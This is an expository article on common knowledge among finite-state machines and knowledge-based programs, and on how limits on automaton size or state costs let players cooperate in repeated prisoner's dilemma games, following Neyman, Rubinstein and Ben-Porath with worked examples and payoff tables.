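Under the definition by local events, the event that φ is common knowledge is local to every agent, meaning that each agent's local state determines whether φ is common knowledge. So if φ stops being common knowledge, every agent's local state must change at that moment.

φ therefore cannot be common knowledge while one machine is in state a and another is in state b if the first might next leave a and forget φ while the second stays in b. If it were, φ would still be common knowledge afterwards, because the second machine's state would not have changed. The first machine would then still know φ, contradicting the assumption that it forgets. This holds even in runs where no machine forgets.

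Even two simple machines that listen for a bell can lose common knowledge by forgetting. Each enters a state Rung when the bell rings and returns to a state Blank one tick later unless the bell rings again. In Rung they have common knowledge that the bell has rung at least once. When they return to Blank they both lose it, although it remains true that the bell has rung. If the second machine sometimes takes an extra tick to return, it may be in Rung while the first is in Blank. The first is also in Blank before the bell has ever rung. A chain of indistinguishable points therefore leads back to a time before the first ring, so the machines never have common knowledge that the bell has rung, even when both are in Rung. A designer can avoid this by having both machines clear their memories on one shared signal. By the same reasoning, agents must also gain common knowledge at the same time,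 which is a problem when a message's delay is uncertain.

### Running a rule that mentions knowledge

Since a machine acts on its state, one can ask when a finite machine can follow a rule of the form "if you know X, do Y". Such rules make up the knowledge-based programs that Halpern and Moses used for the sender. Knowledge depends on the program's runs, and the runs depend on the program, but *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) explains that this circularity is not vicious. To test whether an ordinary machine implements a rule, one generates its runs, works out what it knows in them and checks that it acts as the rule prescribes. A rule may have one implementation, several or none.

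A knowledge-based program can have several implementations, as in a robot example that van der Meyden uses in his lecture slides *Knowledge-Based Programs*. The robot starts at position 0 on a line, and at each tick the environment either pushes it one step to the right or leaves it where it is. Its sensor gives the position with an error of at most one. The goal is the stretch from 2 to 4, and the rule is "halt if you know that you are in the goal". Suppose that the robot's local state is just its current sensor reading.

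Halting only on a reading of 3 implements the rule, because that reading puts the robot at 2, 3 or 4. A reading of 4 might mean position 5, since this robot can drift through the goal without ever getting a reading of 3. The robot never halts outside the goal, but it may never halt.

Halting on any reading of 3 or more also implements the rule. For this robot, a reading of 4 shows that it is in the goal, because to reach 5 it would have had to pass through 4, where every possible reading is at least 3 and it would have halted. This robot cannot overshoot, and it halts as long as the environment keeps pushing it. Each robot follows the rule correctly given what it knows, and they know different things because they behave differently.

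A clock removes the ambiguity. At time 3 the robot can be no further than position 3, so a reading of 4 means it is at exactly position 3. A robot that can tell the time knows this and must halt, which rules out the version that halts only on a reading of 3. In general, if agents can always tell the time and the rule's tests do not mention the future, there is essentially one way to follow the rule. What an agent knows at time n depends only on what else could be the case at time n, which depends only on actions already taken, so we can work out the behaviour one time step at a time.

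No finite machine has such a clock, but a finite machine can sometimes act exactly as if it had one. Gammie's *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (2026), the current edition of a development from 2011, gives an algorithm that builds the machine and a proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. Suppose the environment has k states and agents base their knowledge on the time and their present observation. Instead of the time, the automaton stores the set of environment states possible at the present tick and the subset that fits its own observation. The set of possible states at each tick determines the set at the next, and there are at most 2^k such sets, so the sequence eventually repeats.

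Perfect recall is harder. The same idea works for a single agent, because the automaton can store the set of environment states that fit everything the agent has observed, and there are again at most 2^k such sets. For several agents, van der Meyden (1996) showed in *Finite state implementations of knowledge-based programs* that a finite machine exists if the possible histories can be mapped onto a finite structure without changing the truth of any statement about what the agents know. He also proved that for some rules no finite machine exists. One agent's test may depend on what the others did, which depended on their own tests a moment earlier, and so on back to the start, so the reasoning can grow deeper with every tick.

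Broadcasting helps because when all agents hear the same thing at the same moment, their uncertainty about one another never becomes more complicated than it was at the start. But broadcasting is not sufficient alone, and Gammie's algorithm also requires that the rule never leave an agent a choice between actions. Van der Meyden allowed such choices but divided each action into a part that everyone sees and a part that affects only the agent's own private state. Gammie ran the algorithm on the robot and on the muddy children puzzle, in which children work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) deals with the difficulty differently, by leaving loops out of the programming language so that every program ends.

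### Checking what agents know

Agents that forget are easier to analyse. If each agent's local state is only its present observation, a computer can check a statement about knowledge and common knowledge in time proportional to the size of the environment multiplied by the length of the statement. Van der Meyden, in *Dynamics of Common Knowledge*, contrasts this with perfect recall, using a message that arrives either at once or one second after it is sent. A sender that observes only "I have sent it" never knows that the message has arrived. A sender that remembers its observations tick by tick knows after one second. If the message came at once, the receiver by then knows that the sender knows. The sender cannot be sure of this, because a delayed message would only just have arrived, and the receiver would not know how long ago it was sent. Each further second adds two levels of "everyone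 knows", but the message's arrival never becomes common knowledge. Finite automata cannot keep gaining levels in this way, because after a fixed number of levels, adding another changes nothing.

For agents with perfect recall, how hard it is to check a statement depends on which words it may contain. In *Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, van der Meyden reports a theorem he proved with Nikolay Shilov in 1999. With "knows", "next" and "until", a program can always settle the question, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time it needs. Adding common knowledge makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. The problem is decidable with common knowledge if "until" is removed.

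A sketch shows how the combination leads to undecidability. Suppose the environment prints two rows of symbols, one column per tick. One row describes the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited storage, and the other describes the tape one step of computation later; either row may be the later one. Alice sees only the top row and Bob only the bottom. A chain of indistinguishable histories follows the computation from step to step, so whether a fact is common knowledge can depend on whether the computation ever halts, which no procedure can decide in general. The "until" operator lets a single statement cover histories of every length, and so tapes of every length. The construction fails if the players are finite automata, because they cannot remember a row of arbitrary length.

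Later work has mostly avoided the obstacle. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model Checking an Epistemic mu-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, identify a large class of statements that a program can check under perfect recall, restricted specifically to exclude any form of common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) meets a similar obstacle with agents' knowledge of one another's strategies. It proves that a program can check statements about such knowledge using a finite part of each agent's information, which is enough because a statement nests "knows" a limited number of times. Common knowledge has no such limit, and whether a program can check statements that include it is an open question.

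## Neyman's result: a machine that cannot count to the last round

The robots and bell-listeners of the previous section lose something useful when they forget, but in a repeated game both players can gain from using machines that cannot keep track of the round. One of the first economic papers on automata was about this effect.

Herbert Simon had been urging economists since the 1950s to study bounded rationality, the behaviour of people with limited memory and ability to calculate. Rubinstein did so in 1986 using automata, an idea he credited to unpublished notes by Marschak and McGuire and a 1981 survey of repeated games by Robert Aumann. According to Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1997), Aumann mentioned modelling a limited player either as a finite automaton or as someone who recalls only the last few rounds.

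Rubinstein also listed related work. Futia had applied an algebraic measure of complexity to rules for deciding when to stop searching, and Varian, in an unpublished paper, had measured the complexity of a social choice rule by counting states. Others had used bounded rationality to explain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Radner let players settle for strategies that were almost best replies, Smale let them remember only a kind of average of past payoffs, and Green restricted them to a class of strategies that differed in cost. As Rubinstein describes it, none of this work had finite automata playing a game against each other, which fits the credit that Gonczarowski and Moses give to Neyman and Rubinstein.

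Neyman came to the subject from stochastic games, in which the players' moves affect which game they play next. In the spring of 1983 Alan Hoffman, who was visiting Jerusalem, told him about engineers who had played noughts and crosses on SEAC, an American computer of the early 1950s. Hoffman had wondered what game theorists would think of a fair game that becomes unfair once programs restrict the players. This led Neyman to ask how far a larger machine can exploit a smaller one, and then whether limited machines might cooperate. Ben-Porath settled the first question in a 1986 master's thesis.

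### Ten rounds against grim

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, know this, and add up their payoffs. In round 10 there are no later rounds to affect, so each defects whatever has happened before. Moves in round 9 therefore can't affect round 10, so each defects in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Both players end with 0, although each could have had 20 by cooperating.

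A similar argument covers every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. In the last round in which either player might cooperate, that player could defect instead and keep defecting. She would gain 1 in that round and lose nothing later, because both players were going to defect and earn 0 from then on. Neyman adds that constant defection is still the only outcome if the players can coordinate through shared signals or messages. He contrasts this with experiments, in which people achieve some cooperation.

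Now each player must choose an automaton, which plays all ten rounds. Suppose one player chooses grim. The table shows what the other player's machine earns, depending on when it first defects. Since grim then defects in every later round, the machine earns the most by continuing to defect too.

| First defection against grim | Total over ten rounds | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 1 |
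| Round 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Round 8 | 17 | 8 |
| Round 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Round 10 | 21 | 10 |

Only a first defection in round 10 does better than 20, and that takes at least ten states. Grim plays only C through round 10 against such a machine, so the machine receives the same input after every round. If it were in the same state in rounds i and j, with i before j, it would pass through the same states after round i as after round j. Its round-10 state would then also have occurred j − i rounds earlier, and it would have defected there, before round 10. The ten rounds therefore need ten different states. A chain of ten states is enough, with cooperation in the first nine and defection in the last.

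If each player's machine is limited to some number of states between 2 and 9, grim against grim is therefore an equilibrium, and the machines cooperate in all ten rounds. The same is true of tit for tat against itself. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* state this for any number of rounds n and any limit from 2 to n − 1.

With a bound of 1, both players do best to defect, because a one-state machine cannot punish anyone. Constant defection remains an equilibrium under every larger bound, even those that make cooperation possible, because the best reply to a machine that always defects is to defect.

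The counting argument is a case of a general rule in Neyman's survey. A strategy's continuation after a history that can arise is its plan for the rest of the game. The smallest machine that carries out the strategy has exactly one state for each different continuation. "Cooperate nine times, then defect" has a different continuation after each number of rounds from 0 to 9, so its smallest machine has ten states.

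Aumann's other model, limited recall, gives a different measure of complexity. If both players have cooperated so far, a player who recalls only the last eight rounds has the same memory before round 9 as before round 10, and so must make the same move in both. Such a player therefore cannot cooperate in round 9 and defect in round 10, as an automaton with a chain of ten states can. Yet an automaton may need 4⁸ = 65,536 states to imitate players with eight-round recall in general.

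### What the machine knows in round 10

If a machine with fewer than ten states faces a cooperating opponent, it is in the same state in round 10 as in some earlier round. One of its cells therefore contains both rounds, so in round 10 the machine does not know that the round is the last. Allowing other opponents adds runs to the system, which can only enlarge the cells, so the conclusion holds for any set of runs that includes the one against the cooperating opponent.

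A chain of nine states comes close. It counts the first eight rounds exactly and then stays in its ninth state for rounds 9 and 10, where it knows that at most one more round will follow but not whether one will. If the ninth state defects, the machine defects in both rounds and gets 19. If it cooperates, the machine gets 20.

When grim plays grim, each machine is in its C state for all ten rounds. The two have common knowledge that the game lasts ten rounds, since this holds at every point of the system, but neither knows which round it is. Backward induction requires players to know both the length and the current round, because it starts from a player who can act on the fact that it is round 10.

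The argument relies on an opponent whose moves give no information about which round it is. If the opponent always defects for the first time in round 9, tit for tat knows in its D state that round 10 has come, as it knew round 6 in an earlier example. The opponent needs nine states to do this, and its defection lets tit for tat identify the round without counting. Two machines that vary their moves may be able to count more rounds together than either could alone, since they can pass through more pairs of states than either machine has states. Grim does not help the other machine count, because it makes the same move in every round until someone defects.

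### Machines with more states than rounds

So far, both machines have been too small to count to ten. Now suppose that one player may use ten states and the other at most eight. The larger machine cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. If the opponent defects early, it moves at once to its tenth state and punishes from there. Against grim it earns 21, the most that any machine can. Grim earns 17, and the player who chose it cannot do better, because an eight-state machine that defects first in round k earns 2k + 1, which is at most 17.

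This pair is therefore an equilibrium with nine rounds of full cooperation, in which only one machine knows when the game is about to end. In a game of N rounds, the totals are 2N − 3 and 2N + 1, so both machines' average payoffs per round approach 2 as N grows.

If both players may use ten states or more, cooperation fails again, at least when each player picks one machine. If either machine ever cooperates, there is a last round in which one does. The player who chose that machine could replace it with one that ignores the opponent and plays a fixed list of ten moves, matching the old machine's moves before that round and playing D from then on. The new machine needs at most ten states and earns one point more.

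Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) deals with this harder case too. Here the choosers use mixed strategies, each picking a machine at random from a large collection, with known probabilities. In the version Neyman gives in his survey, the theorem holds for any whole number k. If the number of rounds N is large enough, and both bounds lie between N^(1/k) and N^k, then some mixed equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 3 and a million rounds, the bounds could be anywhere from 100 states to 10¹⁸. The theorem does not specify how long the game must be.

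In these equilibria, the machines use up their spare states on something other than counting. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) gave a proof that the Illinois slides outline, and the slides compare its opening to an exchange of business cards:

1. Each machine plays a string of d moves, its card, which its chooser has drawn at random.
2. The machines spend d more rounds evening out any difference in score that the cards have caused.
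3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They play back the two cards, combined into one string, to prove that they remember them, and return to step 3.

If either machine departs from this pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

To make all cards equally good to hold, each machine can follow its card with the card's opposite, playing C for D and D for C. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 3 in a round if the opponent cooperates, less 1 if she cooperates herself. Over the 2d rounds each machine cooperates exactly d times, so each gets 3d − d = 2d whatever the cards were. To combine the cards, the machines play C where the two cards agree and D where they differ. Both then make the same moves and get equal payoffs, and a machine that has forgotten the opponent's card can only guess what to play.

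A numerical example shows why this discourages counting. Suppose a card has ten moves, so there are 1,024 possible cards. The loop consists of 90 rounds of cooperation and ten of playing back, and the game lasts 1,020 rounds, enough for the opening and ten trips round the loop. A machine has to remember the opponent's card throughout, so it needs a separate copy of the loop for each card, or 102,400 states. The opening takes 11,263 more and the punishment takes one, for a total of 113,664. Suppose the bound is exactly this total. Each player earns 1,920 points on average, or about 1.88 a round.

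The machine has over a hundred times as many states as the game has rounds, but it needs them all. To defect at the end against one particular card, it must distinguish the tenth trip round the loop from the first nine. That takes nine extra copies of the loop for that card, which the machine can get only by giving up about nine other cards. It then has 1 chance in 1,024 of gaining a single point, and 9 chances in 1,024 of meeting a card it can no longer play back, in which case the opponent defects for the rest of the game and the machine loses about 1,700 points. A full proof must also rule out cleverer ways to save states, such as sharing them between cards, but these are very unlikely to make deviating worthwhile.

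Suppose each machine's local state includes the card that its chooser built into it. Once the opening is over, each local state of one machine occurs with exactly one local state of the other, so the machines have common knowledge of both cards and of their position in the loop. Neither knows which trip round the loop it is on, because the states that could have kept count are used to record the opponent's first ten moves.

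### The exact conditions on size

Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), extends the result to machines that each have N states or more, as long as one of the two bounds grows more slowly than any exponential function of N. The survey includes a closely related theorem for general two-player games. For the prisoner's dilemma, this theorem requires only that the smaller bound grow without limit while its logarithm becomes negligible compared with N. Any power of N satisfies this condition, and so does 2^√N. The larger bound can be arbitrarily large, as it could in the example with eight states and ten.

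Under these conditions the equilibria include far more than cooperation. Every pair of average payoffs that repeated play can produce, and that gives neither player less than 0, is close to the payoffs of some equilibrium. One such pair is 0 for a player who always cooperates and 8/3 for an opponent who cooperates in one round out of three. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore explains how rational choosers could end up cooperating in a finite game, without predicting that they will.

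When both bounds are exponential in N, the equilibria are those of the unrestricted game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect in every round. This is because a machine with enough states can store the opponent's whole history. The number of possible histories doubles with each round. In a ten-round game, the possible histories before each round add up to 1,023, so a machine with 1,023 states can carry out any strategy, and a higher bound restricts nothing. Neither theorem covers bounds in between, such as 2^(N/100).

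In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, student slides on the paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, Yue and Mengrui call the cooperative result fragile because a larger automaton can earn more. But the gain is small if the opponent's machine stays small. In the ten-round example, the larger machine gets 21 instead of 20.

Mistakes are a more serious weakness. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that models of this kind usually produce cooperation by making the machine follow a pattern so complex that it takes all the machine's power, and that such a pattern will collapse under noise. In the business-card example, the two machines make 2,040 moves between them. If each move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 87 per cent, and a single error can set off defection for the rest of the game. Grim has the same defect, but tit for tat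 can recover if the opponent cooperates again.

The explanation also fits some experiments badly. Anyone can count to ten, so a shortage of states cannot be why people cooperate in a ten-round game. The explanation is more plausible for long games, or for players who follow a simple routine without keeping count.

### How much larger a machine must be to win

Hoffman's question about unfair programs is easiest to study in a game of pure conflict. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 2 wins a point from player 1 if the coins match, and loses one if they differ. With unrestricted strategies the game is fair, because either player can toss the coin each time. Now suppose that each player chooses an automaton to play the game forever, and that player 2's is larger. Player 2 would win every round if the larger automaton could compute player 1's next move.

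Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) shows that the benefit of a moderate advantage in size disappears as both machines grow. Even if the larger machine's size is a polynomial in the smaller one's, such as its square or its hundredth power, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, which is 0 for matching pennies.

The proof gives player 1 a simple strategy. She tosses a coin n times before the game and builds a machine with n states that repeats the results for ever, ignoring the opponent. To win much more than half the rounds, player 2's machine must start some repetition of the cycle in a state from which it will match many more than half of the n tosses. For any one state, the probability of this falls exponentially as n grows. With 1,000 tosses, the chance of matching at least 600 from a given state is below 1 in 400 million. For a machine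 with a million states, the probability that any state does this well is at most a million times larger, so it is still below 1 in 400.

All the randomness here comes from the chooser, since the machine is deterministic. Neyman points out that the theory becomes trivial for games of pure conflict if machines may randomise as they play. A one-state machine that tosses a coin every round is then as safe as any other.

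An exponentially larger machine does win, and Neyman's survey sketches how. The machine stores a long list of random guesses at the opponent's next n moves, each with a guess at where the opponent's states begin to repeat. It tries the guesses in turn until one succeeds, then repeats the same moves and wins every round from then on. Each guess succeeds with probability at least 1 in n × 2ⁿ, so a list much longer than n × 2ⁿ almost certainly contains one that works. Against a ten-state opponent, the list must be much longer than 10,240 guesses, and each guess takes ten states to store.

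Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that player 2 needs a machine with about 2^k states to predict practically every move of a k-state machine in matching pennies. Player 2's success does not jump suddenly at that size. With 1.999^k states, the larger machine still wins nearly every round, though a small shortfall remains however large k becomes. They left open how well the larger machine can predict at intermediate rates of growth.

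They also left open how long prediction takes, which matters for finite games. If the number of rounds is much larger than k log k, an opponent with unlimited memory can learn to predict a machine with k states. Neyman conjectured that if the number of rounds is much smaller than k log k, even unlimited memory gives no advantage.

The quantity k log k also appears in *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2016). They imagine an observer who watches a machine with m states play, knowing its size but not its transition table. If the opponent has two moves, such a machine could follow roughly m^m strategies, so identifying the right one takes about m log m bits of information, which limits how unpredictable the machine can be over the whole game. For 1,024 states, the limit is about 10,000 bits, the equivalent of 10,000 coin tosses.

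Two machines that respond to each other can come near this limit, while a machine that ignores its opponent repeats itself after at most m rounds. Gossner and colleagues show that a pair of machines with m states each can produce a large share of all the sequences whose period is at most about m log m, up to a constant factor. The second player may contribute as little as a fixed input that repeats after about log m rounds, which is enough for the first machine to generate random-looking sequences of length around m log m. Similarly, tit for tat needs few states to track the time in the ten-round game when its opponent's schedule supplies that information.

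A larger machine has much less of an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma than in matching pennies. The worst that either player can do to the other is defect, which holds the other's average to 0 and takes one state. Prediction does not make this threat stronger. A larger machine can still gain by detecting the end of the game, but only a point or so in total. Size limits also produce cooperation between Turing machines, whose size is measured by program length. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* credits results of this kind to Megiddo and Wigderson (1986) and to Lacote (2005).

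### Rational choosers, limited machines

Neyman stresses in his 1985 abstract that the result does not depart from strict utility maximisation or from complete information. The players who choose the machines are as rational as in ordinary game theory. They know the payoffs, the number of rounds and the bounds, and they can calculate without limit; only the machines that carry out their decisions are limited.

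A chooser in the ten-round game therefore knows that round 10 is the last and that defecting in it would raise her payoff. She cannot use this knowledge because she makes her only decision before round 1, and no machine available to her can act on it. If she could replace the machine between rounds, a one-state machine would be enough for each round. For round 10 she would choose one that defects, her opponent would do the same, and backward induction would lead both to defect in every round. The result therefore depends on commitment to a single machine as well as on limited memory.

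This division of labour is natural when an engineer programs a device or an organisation writes rules for its staff, but it is harder to accept as a description of one person. Someone who designs the business-card machine, with its 113,664 states, does far more thinking than it takes to count to 1,020. The same objection applies to Rubinstein's 1986 model. He acknowledges that it includes the effort of operating a rule but leaves out the effort of working out which rule is best.

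Complete information also means that the bounds are common knowledge among the choosers. The result depends on this common knowledge more in some equilibria than in others.

In the ten-round game, choosers may still pick grim when they have considerable doubt about each other's bounds. Suppose each chooser knows her own bound, which is at least 2, and thinks the other's bound is ten or more with probability p. Both know p and know that it applies to each of them independently. Those with bounds below ten choose grim, and the others choose the machine that defects in round 10.

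- A chooser with grim expects 20 − 3p, because the opponent may exploit her in the last round. With nine states, she could defect in round 9 and be sure of 19. She keeps grim if p is at most 1/3. With eight states or fewer, she always keeps it.
- A chooser with ten or more states expects 21 − 3p from defecting in round 10, since the opponent may be doing the same. Defecting in round 9 would give her 19. She waits for round 10 if p is at most 2/3.

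So if p is 1/3 or less, nobody wants to change machines, and the players cooperate for at least nine rounds. The choosers only need to think it likely enough that both machines are too small to count. This does not have to be common knowledge, although in this example the probability itself is. If p is above 2/3, even a chooser with a large machine wants to defect in round 9, and backward induction begins.

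The business-card equilibrium is less robust to ignorance of the bound, because the length of the card has to match it. Suppose both choosers plan for 113,664 states and one of them has only half as many. Her machine can store only about half of the possible cards, so cooperation breaks down in about half of all games. If she secretly has 921,600 extra states, she can add nine more copies of the loop for every card. Her machine can then identify the last round, whatever card it meets, and defect there. She gains one point and the opponent loses three. An opponent who suspected this would want to defect earlier, if his own machine could identify the right round.

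## Rubinstein's game between machines whose states cost something

In Neyman's model, the limits on states are set outside the game, and a player can use states within those limits at no cost. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein replaced the limits with a cost for each state. A player may choose a machine of any finite size, but each state it contains slightly reduces her payoff in every round, whether or not the machine ever enters that state. This reduction represents the cost of operating a rule of behaviour.

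The players now repeat the prisoner's dilemma infinitely. Two finite machines must eventually settle into a cycle, and a player's payoff is her average over that cycle. The fee for states is vanishingly small, so she always prefers the machine with the higher average and, between machines with equal averages, the one with fewer states.

The equilibrium, which Rubinstein calls semi-perfect, must also hold at every stage of play. If a chooser could look at the state of the opponent's machine after any round and install a new machine of her own for the rest of the game, she would not want to, because no replacement would earn more and no smaller one would earn the same. This option is only a test of the equilibrium, since the choosers cannot actually replace their machines during the game.

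Without the fee, restricting players to finite machines would rule out very little. Two machines can cycle through the four outcomes in any fixed whole-number proportions that give each player an average of at least 0. Each machine has one extra state, in which it defects forever if the other departs from the cycle. Neither player can do better by switching machines, even to an infinite one. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Even the smallest fee eliminates most of these equilibria.

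### Why grim fails against grim

When grim plays grim, both machines cooperate in every round and neither ever enters its D state. A player can therefore replace grim with the one-state machine that always cooperates. She still earns 2 a round and uses one state fewer, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Tit for tat against itself is not an equilibrium either, for the same reason.

The swap leaves her open to exploitation. If the choosers took turns improving their machines, play would deteriorate quickly:

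| Player 1's machine | Player 2's machine | Average payoffs | Who can improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Grim | 2, 2 | Player 1, by dropping the D state |
| Always cooperate | Grim | 2, 2 | Player 2, by always defecting |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | −1, 3 | Player 1, by always defecting |
| Always defect | Always defect | 0, 0 | Neither |

A threat that works is never carried out, so a state used only for punishment is never reached and is not worth the cost of keeping it. Rubinstein compares this to social institutions, organisations and human abilities, which tend to decay when nobody uses them regularly. Threats can survive in his model only if a machine punishes with states that it also needs in normal play.

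### No repeated states, and changes of move together

Let T be the number of rounds in the cycle. In a semi-perfect equilibrium, every state of both machines appears in the cycle, because a player would drop any other state from their machine after its last use. Rubinstein proves two more facts about the cycle.

**In equilibrium, neither machine enters the same state twice within one cycle.** Suppose one did. Of all such repetitions by either machine, take the one with the shortest gap, h rounds, and say that player 1's machine repeats. That machine responds identically to identical moves from both rounds, so player 2 could repeat the h rounds between them or skip them. If those rounds gave her more than her average payoff, she would gain by repeating them, and if they gave her less, she would gain by skipping them. In equilibrium they must therefore give her exactly her average, and she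 can get the same payoff by repeating them forever with a machine of only h states. Her present machine has at least h + 1. It is in a different state in each of the h rounds, because no gap is shorter than h, and in yet another state in the next round, because otherwise both machines would be back where they started and the whole cycle would be only h rounds long. She can therefore get the same payoff with fewer states, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

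**Whenever one player changes her move in the cycle, the other changes his too.** Suppose player 1 switches from D to C between two rounds while player 2 plays C in both. By the first result, player 2's machine must use a different state in each of those rounds, but the second state only counts. He could delete it, stay in the first state while player 1 plays D, and move on when she plays C. Rubinstein's *Complexity Considerations* (1998), a textbook chapter on these games, compares this to two paratroopers, one of whom must jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can skip the counting and jump right after the first.

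Each player of the prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so a cycle consists either entirely of rounds in which both players cooperate or both defect, or entirely of rounds in which either player exploits the other.

### Which payoffs remain

The first case is a cycle of mutual cooperation and mutual defection with at least one cooperative round. Rubinstein rules it out by following a chain of cooperative rounds around the cycle, but a shorter argument also works.

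Player 1's prospects at any place in the cycle are the sum of her payoffs from there to the end of the cycle, after subtracting the cycle's average from each. The round just before the place with the worst prospects must be a cooperative one, because a round that paid 0, less than the average, would make the place before it worse still. If player 1 defects in that round, she gets 3 instead of 2. The opponent's machine can react by moving to any of its states, but all of them belong to the cycle, and it was already about to enter the one that is worst for her. She can therefore rejoin the cycle wherever the machine goes, with prospects no worse than before and one extra point, and do the same the next time round.

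For instance, suppose the machines cooperate for two rounds, defect for one, and start again, so each player averages 4/3 per round. Player 1 can defect in the second cooperative round. The worst the other machine can do in response is go to its defecting state, as it would have done anyway, so she earns 2 + 3 + 0 every three rounds, an average of 5/3.

The only equilibrium in this family is constant defection, with one state each and payoffs of (0, 0). In the other family, each round pays either (3, −1) or (−1, 3). If a fraction p of the rounds favours player 1, she averages 4p − 1 and her opponent averages 3 − 4p. Both averages must be above 0, since a one-state machine that always defects guarantees at least 0, so p lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. Rubinstein shows that every such fraction occurs in some equilibrium. Payoffs of (2, 2) never occur in equilibrium. Because the two averages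 always add up to 2, the players together get at most half of what full cooperation would pay.

### Taking turns with two states

The simplest of these equilibria uses two machines with the same table. Rubinstein later named their states Give and Take in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2018).

| State | Move | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
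| Take | D | Give | Take |
| Give | C | Take | Take |

Player 1's machine starts in Take and player 2's in Give. In round 1, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets −1. The payoffs then swap every round, so each player averages 1.

Take is both a state of normal play and the punishment. If player 2 refuses to give, player 1's machine stays in Take and keeps defecting until he does, so he earns 0 in each round he refuses. Against this opponent, a one-state machine that always defects averages 0, and one that always cooperates averages 1/2, since it earns −1 and 2 in turn. Player 2 needs both states to average 1, the most any machine can average. Neither player can delete Take to save the fee, because each needs it every second round to collect 3.

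Less equal cycles take more states. If player 1 takes twice for each time she gives, the cycle lasts three rounds, each machine needs three states, and the average payoffs are 5/3 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. Player 2 must count his two rounds of giving. He cannot avoid counting by watching player 1 as the paratrooper does, because she plays D in both rounds and he should switch to D in the same round that she plays C, before he sees her move.

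### The place in the cycle as common knowledge

In *Complexity Considerations*, Rubinstein remarks that in equilibrium each machine "knows" the other's state (the quotation marks are his). Defining knowledge by cells makes this remark exact and allows a stronger one about common knowledge, which is worked out here and is not in his papers.

In the system that contains only the cycle, repeated forever, each machine has T states and enters each of them once per cycle. Every state of one machine therefore occurs together with exactly one state of the other, and the graph that links states occurring at the same moment consists of T separate pieces, each a single edge between two states. No chain of indistinguishable points leads from one place in the cycle to another, so the current place is common knowledge in every round. Whatever one machine knows is also common knowledge, so all the levels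 of "everyone knows" are equivalent.

In round 7 of the alternation, the machines have common knowledge that player 1 is taking, that player 2 will take next, and that the round number is odd. Neither knows that it is round 7, because each is in the same state in every odd round.

The fee produces this match between the two machines' information. If one state of player 1's machine occurred with two states of player 2's, the state of player 2's machine would sometimes identify the place in the cycle when the state of player 1's did not. Rubinstein's first result shows that player 2 could then earn more, or earn the same with fewer states. In equilibrium, therefore, neither machine carries more information than the other about the place in the cycle.

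This common knowledge, however, depends on excluding every other run. Suppose that in some runs one machine plays the wrong move once. If player 2's machine plays D by mistake in Give, it moves to Take as usual, but player 1's machine has seen a D and stays in Take. Both machines then defect forever, since each stays in Take until the other cooperates. Adding these runs connects the graph, because each machine's Take state now occurs with both states of the other. The place in the cycle is then never common knowledge, even in the run without mistakes. A machine in Give still knows that the other is in Take, but a machine in Take can't tell whether the other is in Give or Take.

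### Opening with a show of punishment

Steady cooperation returns if choosers pick a machine once and can't revise it. Rubinstein had mentioned an example in 1986 as a pair that fails his stricter test, and Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied equilibria of this ordinary kind, in which each machine need only be a best choice at the start. In the example both players use the same machine:

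| State | Move | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show (start) | D | Show | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | C | Cooperate | Show |

Both players defect in round 1 and cooperate from round 2 on, so each averages 2. A player who defects later gets 3 and then faces Show, where she can get at most 0 before cooperation resumes, so she averages at most 1.5 over the two rounds. Always defecting also earns an average of 1.5, and always cooperating earns −1 a round because the opponent's machine never leaves Show. Two states are therefore worth having, and the players keep the punishing state because they use it in the opening round.

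Under the 1986 test the pair fails in round 2, because Show is no longer needed by then and either player would delete it if she could. The rest of the analysis can stay the same, so whether the model permits cooperation depends on whether a player can drop a capacity for punishment after displaying it. The 1986 version better fits an organisation that disbands its enforcement staff once everyone complies, and the 1988 version better fits a device that nobody can reprogram after delivery.

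Show occurs only in round 1, so in that round the machines have common knowledge that the game has just begun. From round 2 on, they have common knowledge that both will cooperate forever, but they don't know how long they have been cooperating.

The 1988 paper is more general in other ways. It covers any two-player game, lets players discount later payoffs, and allows any preferences that rise with the payoff and fall with the number of states, so a player may accept a lower payoff to use a simpler machine. If a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much as one now, the machine with the Show state remains an equilibrium, for a small enough fee, when δ is above 1/2. This is because defecting yields 3 and then 0 over two rounds, which must be less than the 2 + 2δ from cooperating.

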